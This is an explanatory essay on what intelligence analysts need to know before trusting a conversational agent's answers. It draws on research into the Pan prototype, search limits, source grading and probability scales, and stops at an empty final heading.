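# What intelligence analysts need to know about a conversational agent before trusting it in an investigation

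## Analysts, conversational agents and the problem of trust

Intelligence analysts gather and interpret information to advise police, military or government decision makers. Some can now query their data through a conversational agent, software that takes questions and replies in ordinary language. *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of the trouble this can cause. An analyst asks, "Is there a link between Person A and Person B?" and the agent replies, "No link found."

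The analyst cannot tell from "No link found" what the agent counted as a link or how far it searched. Suppose the data are in a knowledge graph, a database that stores entities (people, phones, vehicles, places, organisations) as points and the relations between them as links. Person A owns a phone, that phone once called a second phone, and Person B uses the second phone. A search for direct links between A and B finds nothing, and neither does a search that allows one entity in between. A search that allows two finds the call. All three searches are fair readings of the question, but the first two return "No link found".

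Searching further out is not always better. If every entity had twenty links, a search four links out could reach as many as 160,000 entities, and two strangers who had rung the same taxi firm would count as linked. How far to search depends on the case, so the analyst, who knows the case, should decide.

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) warn in *What are you thinking?* that an analyst who misunderstands an agent's answer during a live investigation may send officers to the wrong place or never reach a vulnerable victim. What analysts need to know about an agent before acting on its answers depends largely on their daily work.

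### The analyst's job

The College of Policing's *Intelligence management authorised professional practice* (2025), the guide for police analysts in England and Wales, distinguishes analysts from researchers. (The National Analyst Business Group has since taken over the guide and is reviewing it.) A researcher searches for, retrieves and compiles information. An analyst may do this too, but also infers what happened, why, and what could happen next. An agent that looks things up does part of the researcher's work. The analyst still draws the inferences, but now from searches that somebody else designed.

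An investigation involves many searches. When a witness reports a suspicious vehicle, the analyst wants to know who owns it and whether it has featured in earlier incidents, and each answer leads to another question. Analysts cannot ask everything in a live case, so they choose questions that fit their scope, which is their current belief about what sort of situation they are facing. Hepenstal and colleagues point out that this leaves analysts open to expectation bias, since they need a narrow scope to ask useful questions. It also makes a false negative more harmful, because an analyst who wrongly believes that A and B have no connection stops asking about B and never runs the later searches that might have exposed the mistake.

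Police commanders use the results to decide which lines of inquiry come first and how seriously to take each suspect. Speed matters to them, and it is the main attraction of an agent. In June 2019 Cressida Dick, then Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, partly blamed low rates of solved crime on the time officers spent sifting phone and computer data. Getting an answer from a knowledge graph can require a query in SPARQL, a formal language that must be written carefully, and typing a question to an agent is much quicker.

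The analyst must also be able to justify each step, sometimes to a court. The College of Policing asks analysts to agree with the person who commissioned the work on which sources they have and have not consulted. When they write up, they should return to the collection plan, identify what they did not receive or find, and assess how that affects their findings. The College of Policing's *Intelligence cycle* (2026) adds that staff should record when they contacted or searched each source. An agent's answer of "No link found" is an awkward entry in such a record because it does not show where the agent looked.

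### Two kinds of agent

Developers of older agents list the types of request the agent can handle, called intentions, and attach a fixed process to each. The software compares each question with patterns or examples for every intention, picks the best match, extracts the entities named in the question and runs the process. In Microsoft's Language Understanding service, for example, a request to book a flight to London matches the booking intention and triggers the booking rules.

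Such an agent fails when someone asks for something its developers did not anticipate. IKEA ran a chatbot named Anna from 2005 to 2015, and customers grew frustrated with how often it misunderstood them. Hepenstal and colleagues also describe a customer who wanted an item collected and got a stock reply that IKEA offered no store pick-up for online orders. A shopper can ring the store instead, but an analyst may never notice that the agent answered a related question rather than the one asked. However, a developer can list every intention in advance and describe what each one does.

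Newer agents run on a large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text and generates its answers word by word. Many can also search and call tools. Asked about Persons A and B, such an agent might write a database query, read the results, decide to try phone records as well, and then compose a paragraph. It doesn't need a set intention for each type of question. Its steps can differ from one question to the next, and may differ when the same question is asked again. The model generates its account of the search in the same way as the rest of its text, so a log of the queries it ran is better evidence of what it did. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, notes that the CIA's Open Source Enterprise had already launched an internal tool in the style of ChatGPT to give analysts better access to open-source intelligence.

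The studies most relevant to analysts' use of these agents come from Britain, from 2019 to 2023, and concern agents that match questions to intentions. Researchers at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and Middlesex University London built a prototype of this kind, named Pan, which runs the processes attached to the matched intention. They wanted Pan to form new intentions as analysts used it, and acknowledged that the same question might then trigger different processes on different days. Still, at any given moment somebody could write down what Pan would do with a given intention. Nobody can do this for an LLM that chooses its own searches, so findings about what analysts want to know may apply to the newer agents more easily than Pan's way of giving them that information.

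### Output, process and system limits

An analyst can understand a single output, the process that produced it, or the limits of the whole system, but understanding one does not guarantee understanding the others.

The analyst wants to see the evidence for the agent's answer. If the agent had answered "yes", it could show the call record, its date and the database that held it, and the analyst could check these without knowing much about the search. There is no such record for a negative answer, so its value depends entirely on the search behind it, which makes the exchange about Persons A and B a good test case.

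To understand the process, the analyst has to know the search's goal and constraints, meaning what the agent was looking for and what it excluded. For example, the analyst needs to know whether the agent accepted only direct links, whether it covered last week or the last five years, and which of several people with the same name it took to be Person A. With this information, the analyst could decide whether the agent ran the search they meant to ask for.

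Checking a single search does not show an analyst the system's limits. Perhaps nobody loaded the phone records, or the agent cannot answer questions about who was near whom. If the graph has no phone records, even a faultless search will miss the call between A and B, and the analyst could inspect every step without finding anything wrong.

*Algorithmic transparency of conversational agents* (Hepenstal, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2019) presents a design framework that defines transparency as the ease with which a user can explain a system's results and can inspect and verify its goals and constraints in context. "In context" refers to the use and the user, including how the user already thinks the system works. An analyst who assumes that "link" includes indirect links needs to be told that it does not, while a colleague who built the search already knows. Makers of consumer products have had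 little reason to provide this kind of transparency. When the paper was written, a user who asked Google Assistant why it had given a particular response could get the joke reply "Let's let mysteries remain mysteries."

### Trust and reliance

Hepenstal and colleagues define trust as the strength of a person's expectation that dealings with another party will turn out well when the situation is uncertain and risky. Trust comes in degrees and shifts with the situation, the person's disposition, past dealings and workload. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an agent's output. Analysts often rely on an agent without fully trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. An analyst with an hour to find a missing person may act on an answer they only half believe. Another may think highly of a tool but still check all its output because a barrister will ask about it.

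An analyst who trusts the agent too much may take "No link found" to mean that no link exists, and move on. Scepticism is part of an analyst's job, and Hepenstal and colleagues worry that trusting a system will gradually make analysts complacent, leading to poor decisions and unnoticed bias.

*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* argues that analysts who trust AI too little may fail in their professional duty. AI systems can process far more material than people can, so an analyst who declines to use them risks breaching the principle that an assessment should draw on all available and relevant information. That principle comes from the Common Analytical Standards, which the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) sets for British assessment bodies. An analyst who refuses the agent and searches by hand will get through fewer records and may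 miss the same call between the same two phones, in which case Person B again drops out of the inquiry.

But this argument holds only if the tool finds things the analyst would otherwise have missed, which needs testing for each kind of question. Under the same standards, analysts should also keep a fully referenced version of their product and record the methods they used. An agent that searches everything but cannot show how it did so helps analysts cover the available information but makes it harder for them to document their methods.

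Increasing analysts' trust is therefore a poor goal for designers. Analysts are better off trusting the agent only on the questions it handles well, and to identify those questions, they need to know something about its processes and limits.

### The rules on uncertainty and sources

Analysts already have rules for stating how sure they are, and an agent's answers have to fit those rules. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued and has since amended. The directive does not apply to purely law enforcement information. The British equivalent for likelihood is the probability yardstick in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The College of Policing also treats the yardstick as the agreed standard for police analysts.

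Both documents tie words to ranges of probability, so that a reader takes "unlikely" the way the analyst meant it. The ranges differ.

| UK probability yardstick | US Directive 203 |
|---|---|
| Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% |
| Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% |
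| Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% |
| Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% |
| Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% |
| Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% |

An event with a 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the UK intelligence scale and "unlikely" on the US one. An LLM may well write "unlikely" too, but unless its developers have tied the word to one of these scales, it doesn't correspond to any particular range. An analyst who turns "No link found" into "there is no link" has made a stronger claim than either scale allows, since neither has a term for zero.

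Analytic confidence describes how well founded a judgement of likelihood is. It depends on how good the information is, how rigorously the analyst examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. PHIA has analysts rate it high, moderate or low and explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from. An analyst might judge it likely that A and B know each other but have low confidence in that judgement because the phone data cover only two weeks. Because people easily confuse confidence with likelihood, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

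The reliability of a source is another separate matter, and British police grade it before any analysis begins. Under the 3×5×2 system in the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*, the officer first grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. The officer then records how the source knows the information, using a letter from A to E. A means the source saw it first-hand. B is for second-hand information supported by separate, first-hand intelligence, and staff must make sure that the support does not come from the same original source. C means the source heard it from another person, D means nobody can assess it, and E means it is suspected to be false. The two grades are independent, so an untested source can still get an A for something they saw themselves. The final 2 stands for two handling codes, which govern sharing.

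An agent can blur these distinctions without making any factual mistake. A figure of 92% beside an answer might be the likelihood that A and B are linked, or it might be a score for how closely the typed question matched a known intention, which doesn't indicate whether A and B are linked. An agent that finds the same anonymous tip in two databases may present it as two reports, making the tip look corroborated.

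Summaries bring a subtler problem, because they can hide how reliable a source is. ODNI requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. According to Federal News Network, it signed a further standard on 2 December 2024 on citing public and commercial information, including services that run on AI. British police, however, keep much of this information out of the main text of their reports. To protect sources, the College of Policing tells staff not to reveal there whether a source is a person or a device, or how close it was to the events, and the grades are recorded in separate fields. An agent that reads and summarises only the main text will therefore drop what the analyst needs to weigh it, and a rumour and an eyewitness account can sound equally reliable.

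## Theories of what an analyst must be able to see

The rules on sources and likelihood cover how analysts grade a report and word a conclusion, but they give little help with judging software that selects which records the analyst sees. Hepenstal and colleagues published the Algorithmic Transparency Framework in 2019 to set out what such software should show. They developed it with defence intelligence in mind, drawing on interviews with a small number of analysts, and later applied it to police work.

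### The Algorithmic Transparency Framework

The framework grew out of VALCRI (Visual Analytics for Sense-making in Criminal Intelligence Analysis), an EU-funded project that developed analysis software for police. Work on VALCRI revealed several ethical problems with such software, including accidental discrimination, the mixing of reliable and unreliable data, and the "Mosaic effect", where harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined. Paudyal and Wong (2018) address another of these problems in *Algorithmic opacity*. They use the term to mean that people cannot look inside a system to check how it reached its results.

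Their remedy was an abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at several levels, with its purpose at the top and its working parts at the bottom. A reader can move up the levels to learn why a part exists, or down to learn how the system achieves its purpose. For a link search, the purpose might be to find out whether two people could know each other. The method, below that, is to look for a path between them in police records, and the lowest level is a line of code that stops the search after three links. An analyst who can see every level can judge whether that line of code defeats the purpose.

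Paudyal later co-wrote the 2019 framework paper. Hepenstal's doctoral thesis, *Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis*, acknowledges that the framework built on an earlier one that Paudyal and others developed in VALCRI.

Explanation, the most familiar part of the framework, means showing the user the data behind a result, often as a picture, and perhaps which features of the data mattered most. Visibility concerns the system's behaviour and lets the user inspect and verify the goals and constraints of each process. Together, they should make the system interpretable, so that the user can follow its reasoning well enough to predict, understand or reject a result.

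The remaining part is context, meaning the task and the user's existing beliefs. In 2021 Hepenstal and colleagues gave an example from Pan. When a user asked who was linked to a phone, Pan returned only people who had taken part directly in a recorded activity with it. This excluded the owner's partner, who lived in the same household. Some analysts would want the partner included and others would not. Better machine learning cannot resolve this ambiguity because it is in the question, so the agent has to show which interpretation it used.

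Research on explainable AI has concentrated on the data behind an output or the internal workings of a model. The framework's main argument, made by Hepenstal and colleagues in 2020, is that explaining these alone does not give analysts enough, because the agent's method may have serious constraints that they know nothing about. Suppose an agent replies "No link found" and explains that the word "link" led its model to match the question to the intention for finding connections. The explanation is correct, but the analyst still doesn't know how far the agent searched.

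*Transparency of What?* offers some independent support for Hepenstal and colleagues' claim that explainable AI leaves out a system's goals. It divides transparency into four forms, which cover an algorithm's goals and uses, its data, how its model functions, and the rationale for its decisions. Explainable-AI methods serve only the last two. Search limits are harder to place, since a full account of how a model functions would include where its search stops. Someone could therefore accept everything Hepenstal and colleagues ask for and still call it explainable AI, so that part of the dispute is about terminology. Under either name, an analyst cannot learn where the search stopped from a list of influential features or an accuracy score.

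### A search that stops at three links

Suppose a knowledge graph shows that Person C owns a phone, that phone called a second phone, the second phone belongs to a garage, and the garage employs Person D. An agent that looks for the shortest path between two entities but stops after three links would miss this four-link connection. *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) reports that Pan's search for connections had the same limit.

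An analyst first asks whether C is linked to the garage. The path is three links long, so the agent answers yes and shows the record behind each link. The analyst can check these records without knowing about the three-link limit.

The analyst then asks about C and D. They are four links apart, so the agent replies "No link found" and has no record to display. It could list every entity it looked at, but the analyst would see only that D was missing and wouldn't know why.

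Let *d* be the number of links on the shortest path between two entities, and *k* the number of links at which the search stops. "Yes" means that *d* is no greater than *k*. "No link found" means that *d* is greater than *k*, or that no path exists. If the result for C and D is "No link found" and the analyst knows that *k* is 3, then C and D are at least four links apart in these records, if they are connected at all. Without knowing *k*, the analyst learns very little, since C and D could be two links apart, or ten.

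Knowing the limit also helps the analyst decide what to do next. A two-link search from either C or D reaches the second phone. An analyst might well try one after learning that the first search stopped at three links, but would have no reason to if they thought it had covered everything.

Positive answers are safer but still need a caveat. Hepenstal and colleagues gave Pan a window where the analyst could read a description of the path search, including a warning that it would not find longer paths or consider multiple routes. Suppose C also lives in a flat with somebody who drives a van registered to the garage. That route is four links long, so the agent would show the phone call, which may have been about a routine repair, and leave out the flatmate. The analyst would then underestimate how close C is to the garage, even though every record on the screen was correct.

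### A three-level model from military robotics

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues examined what people need to see when they supervise robots and unmanned vehicles. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next.

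Their model has three corresponding levels. At level 1, the operator sees the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 adds the agent's predictions, including the chance of success and how uncertain it is. For example, an unmanned vehicle might propose the northern road (level 1) because the southern one is too steep (level 2), and estimate that it will probably arrive by noon (level 3).

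The goals in the Algorithmic Transparency Framework correspond roughly to level 1, and the constraints to level 2. Level 3 has no obvious counterpart because an agent that looks up records makes few forecasts, although analysts still need to predict how it will handle their next question. Hepenstal and colleagues later used the three levels to check whether Pan showed its users enough information.

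The two accounts disagree about what a user can skip. Chen and colleagues think an operator with little time may manage with the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. This would be bad advice for the analyst asking about C and D, because the search limit belongs at the reasoning level. The operator will also soon find out if the vehicle gets stuck, whereas nothing comparable alerts the analyst when an agent misses a link.

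The word "constraint" also has different meanings. Chen and colleagues use it for factors an agent considers when it plans, such as the steepness of a road. An agent with a fixed three-link limit never considers that limit, because a developer set it beforehand. An interface could therefore report everything the agent considered and still omit the limit, so the framework's broader use of the word suits analysts better.

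The two groups largely agree about trust. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They want operators to accept an agent's suggestions when it is right and override them when it is wrong. In later simulation experiments with a robotic squad member and a planning system for unmanned vehicles, Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that operators consistently did better as the agents became more transparent, and regarded the transparent agents as more trustworthy. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to investigations, because supervising a robot involves little of the work of interpreting missing records.

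### How a hidden limit spoils a hypothesis

People usually defend transparency on grounds of accountability, since courts and auditors need to reconstruct what happened. Hepenstal and colleagues also claim that analysts reason worse when they cannot see a system's goals and constraints. If so, analysts need to see an agent's search limits while they work, whereas a log read months later would be enough for accountability.

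They base this on the data-frame theory of sensemaking, which the psychologist Gary Klein and others developed. A frame is the explanatory structure a person uses to make sense of the data, such as a story about who did what. The first few facts suggest a frame, which then guides the search for more facts. As these come in, the person may elaborate the frame, question it or replace it. Analysts rarely have enough information to deduce what happened, so they start with a plausible explanation and test it against the facts.

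Suppose the analyst takes "No link found" at face value and concludes that C has been stealing cars without D's help. To elaborate this frame, the analyst investigates C's other contacts but not D's. Then a witness reports seeing C and D together. This should make the analyst question the frame, but because the database seems to have shown that the two are strangers, the analyst may decide that the witness was mistaken. An analyst who knew that the search had stopped at three links would be more likely to believe the witness and search further.

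The theory therefore predicts that hidden constraints lead to worse hypotheses, even among analysts who read every displayed record correctly. Researchers can test this prediction because it concerns performance, and Hepenstal and colleagues did so in an experiment with ten analysts. The prediction could be wrong for at least two reasons. Analysts might work out the limits from the answers they get. They might also read about a limit and disregard it because it does not fit their frame, since frames affect which facts people take seriously, including caveats.

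The theory also shows a gap in the framework. An investigation is a chain of questions, so a limit on an early search can distort a conclusion reached many searches later, when the analyst may have forgotten the limit. In 2021 Hepenstal and colleagues accepted that explaining each response separately is not enough. They wanted analysts to be able to see constraints across the whole line of inquiry, especially where these affect a critical stage, but left the design of such an interface to future work.

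### The case for showing less

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to add to an operator's workload, because more information on the screen means more to read and attend to. Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker raise another concern in *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), which reports two studies of how users react to transparent systems.

In the first study, users expected a system that explained itself incrementally to perform better, but changed their minds after trying it. Their comments suggested that the constant feedback was distracting and may have undermined their simple rules of thumb for how the system worked. The second study suggested that people may benefit from simplified feedback that helps them build such rules, even if it hides possible errors.

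Analysts may have to defend their findings in court, so they can't easily accept having errors hidden from them. Some rules of thumb should also be corrected. For example, "no link found means that there is no link" will sometimes be false, and "this agent looks three links out" is an equally simple statement that is true. Springer and Whittaker's results are a good reason to spare analysts a running commentary on every process, but a much weaker reason to withhold the search limit.

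Springer and Whittaker propose progressive disclosure, in which the system starts with something simple and adds detail in stages. Hepenstal and colleagues replied in 2021 by proposing to describe processes in terms that analysts would recognise. They used Klein's Recognition-Primed Decision (RPD) model, which describes how experienced people recognise a situation through its goals, cues, expectancies and actions. They hoped that such a description would take less effort to absorb than a technical one, but had not yet fully tested it. Chen and colleagues suggest that graphics can convey some of the information, for instance through the size or opacity of an icon. A picture of a network could similarly fade out at the third link.

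Showing detail in stages works well when the answer is positive, because the analyst sees a path and can open the records behind it. It is riskier when the answer is negative, because an analyst who believes that no link exists has little reason to open a window about search methods and so misses the warning there. The answer itself should therefore state the search limit. "No link found within three links" is only three words longer than "No link found". A fuller description of the method can stay in the window.

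### Built in beforehand, shown afterwards

Hepenstal and colleagues hold that developers must build in transparency from the start, not add it to a finished system, and they describe Pan as "transparent by design". However, after interviewing analysts about an agent's answers, they concluded that "post hoc" explanations, given after the answer, appeared to be sufficient. It seems odd to require transparency from the start if explanations can wait until after the answer.

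The contradiction disappears once we separate when developers make a system inspectable from when a user reads the explanation. Researchers in explainable AI often use "post hoc" for a separate method that produces an account of a model nobody can inspect directly. The analysts, by contrast, were content to learn about the search once they had its result. Pan's developers wrote its descriptions in advance, each for a particular module of code, so an analyst who opens one after the answer can find out what Pan actually ran.

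An LLM's explanation can arrive at the same moment and be much less useful, because the model may describe a search it never ran. In both cases, the explanation's value depends on whether it comes from the process that produced the answer, not on the delay.

Developers can sometimes add transparency later. If an old search tool has a fixed limit of three links, a developer can find the number in the code and display it. *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* presents a staged process for building transparency into real applications to improve users' mental models, and develops and validates it on a commercial fitness app, the Freeletics Bodyweight Coach. But developers cannot recover information that the system never recorded. If an LLM agent chose its own searches last month and nobody kept a log, no later change to the interface will show what it searched for.

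Analysts also need some information before the agent answers. If several people in the database share a name, the analyst should be able to check which one the agent has picked before it starts searching. Pan handles this by showing an identifier for each entity, where it has one, while the analyst is still typing. Analysts need to know beforehand which databases the agent can reach, or they will waste questions on data it doesn't have. They can learn the search limit when the answer arrives, but no later, because they will use that answer to choose the next question.

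## Interviews about past investigations and the system modelled on them

Developers have to decide which questions an agent will answer before they can describe how it searches. To do this, Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed four analysts about cases they had already worked on, and modelled Pan on the results. Three of the analysts came from various police forces and one had a background in defence intelligence. *How analysts think* (Hepenstal, Wong and colleagues, 2019) first reported these interviews and called its analysis preliminary.

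### An hour on one memorable case

The interviewer used the Critical Decision Method, which Gary Klein and others developed in the 1980s to study decisions made outside the laboratory. Experts often struggle to explain their skill in general terms, so the interviewer takes them back through one event in detail. Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model comes from the same research and began with a study of fireground commanders.

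Each interview lasted an hour. The analyst first talked about their daily role, then described a memorable investigation from start to end and sketched a timeline of its key events. The interviewer went back over the timeline and asked what the analyst had noticed, aimed for, expected and done at critical stages. Some questions were about expertise, such as what a novice might have missed. Hepenstal and colleagues concentrated on the critical stages because time is usually short then, and that is when a quick agent would help most.

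Asking analysts about past investigations was a sensible way to start, because they could describe searches that somebody had to run. If asked what they wanted from a conversational agent, they would have had to guess. However, people remember unusual cases better than routine ones, and they may remember an investigation as more orderly than it was.

### From a kidnapping to a list of questions

One analyst described the kidnapping of a vulnerable man. A neighbour suspected a kidnapping, and a witness who saw someone bundle the man into a car alerted the police. At first, nobody knew the motive. The team looked for the victim's associates and previous convictions, examined his phone data and spoke to neighbours.

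The researchers entered the analysts' statements in a spreadsheet. Beside each statement, they summarised the information the analyst had needed, then wrote questions that could get it from an agent and the answers the agent should give. From the account of the abduction, they inferred that the analyst needed to know who lived at the scene, and that this man had learning difficulties and a history of being bullied. They turned this into two questions: "Who lives at Location 1?", which should return Person 1, and "Does Person 1 have vulnerability markers?", which should return yes, for a learning difficulty. Neither answer includes the bullying noted in the summary.

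The same analyst had started by looking up the victim in custody records, the Police National Computer and stop-and-search records, partly to find out who had been in vehicles with him. "You have to keep interrogating lots of different databases," the analyst said. The researchers turned these searches into questions about who was connected to the victim, whether he had featured in earlier incidents, and whether he owned a vehicle. They added that an analyst could cover all of these by asking, "What do you know about the victim?" This would be quicker, but the agent would have to decide what was worth reporting.

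Some of the extracted questions go beyond what the analyst said. In 2020 Hepenstal and colleagues derived "How many vehicles have travelled to the victim's address?" from the same statement, although the statement was about vehicles the victim drove and did not mention his address. The question is reasonable for a kidnapping, but it came from the researchers. The list also leaves out other parts of the work, because no database search can replace a conversation with a neighbour. It is therefore best read as the researchers' view of what a database agent could have done for these analysts.

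### Cues, goals, expectancies and actions

In the RPD model, a person who recognises a familiar kind of situation knows which cues matter, which goals are plausible, what to expect and which actions are likely to work. Hepenstal and colleagues sorted the analysts' statements and the extracted questions under these four headings, and added two headings for the purpose of each search. The table compares the kidnapping with one of the questions they used to design Pan.

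| Aspect | The analyst in the kidnapping case | "Has [victim name] been reported in any activity?" |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | A vulnerable man is missing and a witness reports an abduction | The victim's name and the word "activity" |
| Goals | Understand the motive, the risk to the victim and who the suspects might be | Present a confirmation |
| Expectancies | Existing databases hold information about the victim | The name and the pattern exist in the data |
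| Actions | Search associates, convictions and phone data; speak to neighbours and witnesses | Search for information adjacent to the named entities |
| Why? | Reduce the scope and assess the risk | Retrieve a list to explore further |
| What for? | Direct the next steps | Find new lines of inquiry |

Sorting questions this way shows which ones can share a process. Another analyst had looked for calls to a suspect's phone, then for other calls from a number that stood out. The researchers turned this into "How many times has this number called the suspect's phone?", which has the same structure as the question about vehicles travelling to an address. Answering either one means counting the events that connect the things named, so the same code can answer both once it has the right cues.

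The headings mean different things in the two columns, though. An analyst's goal is to find out why someone took a man and where he might be, while Pan's "goal" is the form of its reply. Analysts draw their expectancies from similar cases, but every question in Pan's original set had the same expectancy, that the data exist. Pan recognises the type of query but not that the investigation is about a kidnapping, so its goal to "present confirmation" only shows an analyst what sort of answer to expect.

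Hepenstal and colleagues found that the model described the analysts' questions succinctly. This gives the model only limited support, because the interviewer had asked specifically about cues, goals, expectations and actions, and an interview built on a different theory might have produced different headings. The interviews could not test whether analysts find descriptions in this form easy to follow, which matters more for Pan.

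### Narrowing the scope

All these questions depended on the analyst's scope. In the kidnapping, the analyst searched partly to narrow it. Hepenstal and colleagues recorded that an analyst who asks for the victim's associates expects the victim to know the offenders. If he does, the police can investigate a limited group instead of everyone in the database. But if a stranger took him, the kidnapper isn't in that group, and investigating its members further won't help.

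The analyst in the phone case described filtering people in a similar way while trying to identify a person of interest. The analyst relied on the fact that "he lived in roughly the right area" and on "layers of background understanding" built up during the investigation. Hepenstal and colleagues found that scope was prominent in the interviews and saw the same risk of missing what lies outside it. Four accounts are enough to show that analysts work this way, but too few to establish how often they lose a suspect as a result.

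A faster agent could make the problem worse by letting the analyst get further into a wrong line of inquiry before anyone questions it. Hepenstal and colleagues would like agents to look outside the scope as well. If the analyst asks whether a man was in an area at a certain time, and he was not, the agent could use the fact that he is recorded as a person to suggest other people who were there. *A granular computing approach to provide transparency of intelligent systems* (Zhang, 2021) describes a system with a separate component for recommending and pursuing lines of inquiry.

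Analysts also wanted to avoid asking obvious follow-up questions. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn these by observing how analysts move from one type of question to the next, which they argue would reduce bias compared with learning from patterns in crime data. It might, but the agent would be learning from people who narrow their scope early. If they nearly always ask about a victim's associates next, the agent will probably recommend the same, and the search will still exclude the stranger.

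### Grouping questions with Formal Concept Analysis

The researchers then labelled each question with the functions an agent would need to answer it. They had too few examples to train software to predict each function separately, so they grouped the questions using Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical method for finding groups in a table of objects and attributes. In Pan, the objects are questions and the attributes are functions, such as a search for adjacent information.

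For any set of objects *A*, let *A*′ be the set of attributes that all of them have. For any set of attributes *B*, let *B*′ be the set of objects that have all of those attributes. The pair (*A*, *B*) is a concept if *A*′ = *B* and *B*′ = *A*. This means that no object outside *A* has all the attributes in *B*, and the objects in *A* have no attribute in common outside *B*.

A table of three questions and four attributes is enough to show how this works. Two attributes are actions (adjacent search and path search) and two are goals (confirm and count).

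| Question | Adjacent search | Path search | Confirm | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the victim been reported in any activity? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2. How many vehicles are in the network? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Is Person C connected to Person D? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Questions 1 and 2 share only adjacent search, and question 3 does not use it, so ({1, 2}, {adjacent search}) is a concept. So is ({1, 3}, {confirm}). The pair ({1}, {adjacent search}) is not a concept, because question 2 also uses adjacent search and question 1 also uses confirm.

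Each question also forms a concept with its own two attributes. The last two concepts are the extremes, one with all three questions and no shared attributes, and the other with all four attributes and no question that has them all. Arranged from the most general to the most specific, the seven concepts form a lattice, in which each concept inherits the attributes of those above it.

Pan uses a concept as an intention only if it is complete, meaning it has a function for every aspect of the RPD model. The three single-question concepts are complete when the table contains only actions and goals. "Adjacent search" alone is incomplete because it specifies where the agent should look but not what it should report. The real table had further attributes, including what to keep in memory for later questions. The method produced ten complete concepts from 658 labelled questions, and these became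 Pan's first intentions.

### Matching a new question to an intention

In *Pan*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented the agent as an early prototype for retrieving information. Like older agents, it extracts the entities from a question and matches the wording to an intention. It uses a text classifier for the matching. The entities become the cues, and the functions attached to the intention write the SPARQL queries, search the graph and put together a reply.

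Hepenstal and colleagues removed the specifics from each question to make the classifier general. For example, "What vehicles are owned by James White?" became "what class are relation instance?", where a vehicle is a class, ownership is a relation and James White is an instance. They trained a simple classifier on top of InferSent, an existing model that turns English sentences into numbers representing their meaning. They set aside 20% of the questions for testing, keeping the proportions of the ten concepts similar in the training and test sets, and the classifier scored over 99%.

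The test set was 20% of the 658 questions, or about 132, so a score above 99% means that the system got at most one wrong. But the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and some would have looked very similar once the names were removed. Analysts outside the project might phrase their questions less predictably.

Some concepts also had many more questions than others, so a classifier could do well overall by handling the common ones. The rare ones had too few test questions to show how well it handled them. The researchers considered the result good enough for their experiment because the classifier could trigger all ten intentions. That seems fair, but the result doesn't show how often Pan would misread questions in a police force.

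Pan's three-link search limit applies even when the match is perfect. A developer could now replace the classifier with an LLM to handle more varied wording and keep the functions behind it. Pan's account of its searches would be as good as before, and its limits would be the same.

### How Pan can describe its own process

Each attribute in Pan runs a code module that its developers described in advance. An intention is a combination of these modules, so Pan can describe it by combining their descriptions. Pan can also compare two intentions by showing which modules differ.

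There are only ten intentions, so a developer could have written their descriptions by hand, even for an ordinary agent with fixed intentions. Pan's design becomes more useful when someone combines the modules in a new way, because the descriptions already exist. Someone still has to keep them accurate. If a developer extends the path search from three links to four without updating the text, Pan will still describe a three-link search.

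Hepenstal and colleagues considered translating each question directly into SPARQL, which would have removed the need for fixed intentions. They rejected this partly because some requests need several processing steps, and partly because there was no clear way to show how an ambiguous word such as "linked" had been interpreted. Anyone who reads SPARQL could check the query itself, but analysts who use an agent to avoid writing SPARQL may not be able to.

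### Adding a new intention

Users can change how Pan matches questions. If they select "This concept answers my question", Pan adds the question to its table with the attributes of the matched intention and retrains the classifier. If the match is poor, Pan suggests alternatives based on the classifier's confidence and on how close they are in the lattice. If users choose one of these, Pan also adds the question and retrains the classifier.

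When no intention fits, the user can build one without writing any code. In the small table above, no question combines a path search with a count, so nothing fits "How many suspects are connected to James White?" The user would select those two attributes from drop-down lists, and the software would add the question as a fourth row and recalculate the lattice. The lattice would gain a complete intention for counting connections and two more general concepts, one for the two questions that use a path search and one for the two that ask for a count.

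Users can combine Pan's existing modules but cannot create new ones. If Pan has no module for comparing journey times, a developer has to write it. Hepenstal and colleagues argue that this is still easier than programming an entire intention, because the new module can work with existing ones. Some combinations are also unavailable, since Pan's "Comparison" goal works only with an action that compares clusters of similar entities. The researchers called the screen for building intentions a proof of concept and left it out of their later trial, so it is unclear whether working analysts could use it without help.

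Letting users teach the agent also carries a risk. An analyst may confirm a match because the answer looks plausible, without noticing that the search was too narrow, and Pan will then treat similar questions the same way. The analysts had stressed that they must be able to retrace their steps and audit their work, so an agent that changes with use needs to record the intention and functions behind each answer.

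### What the interviews could not show

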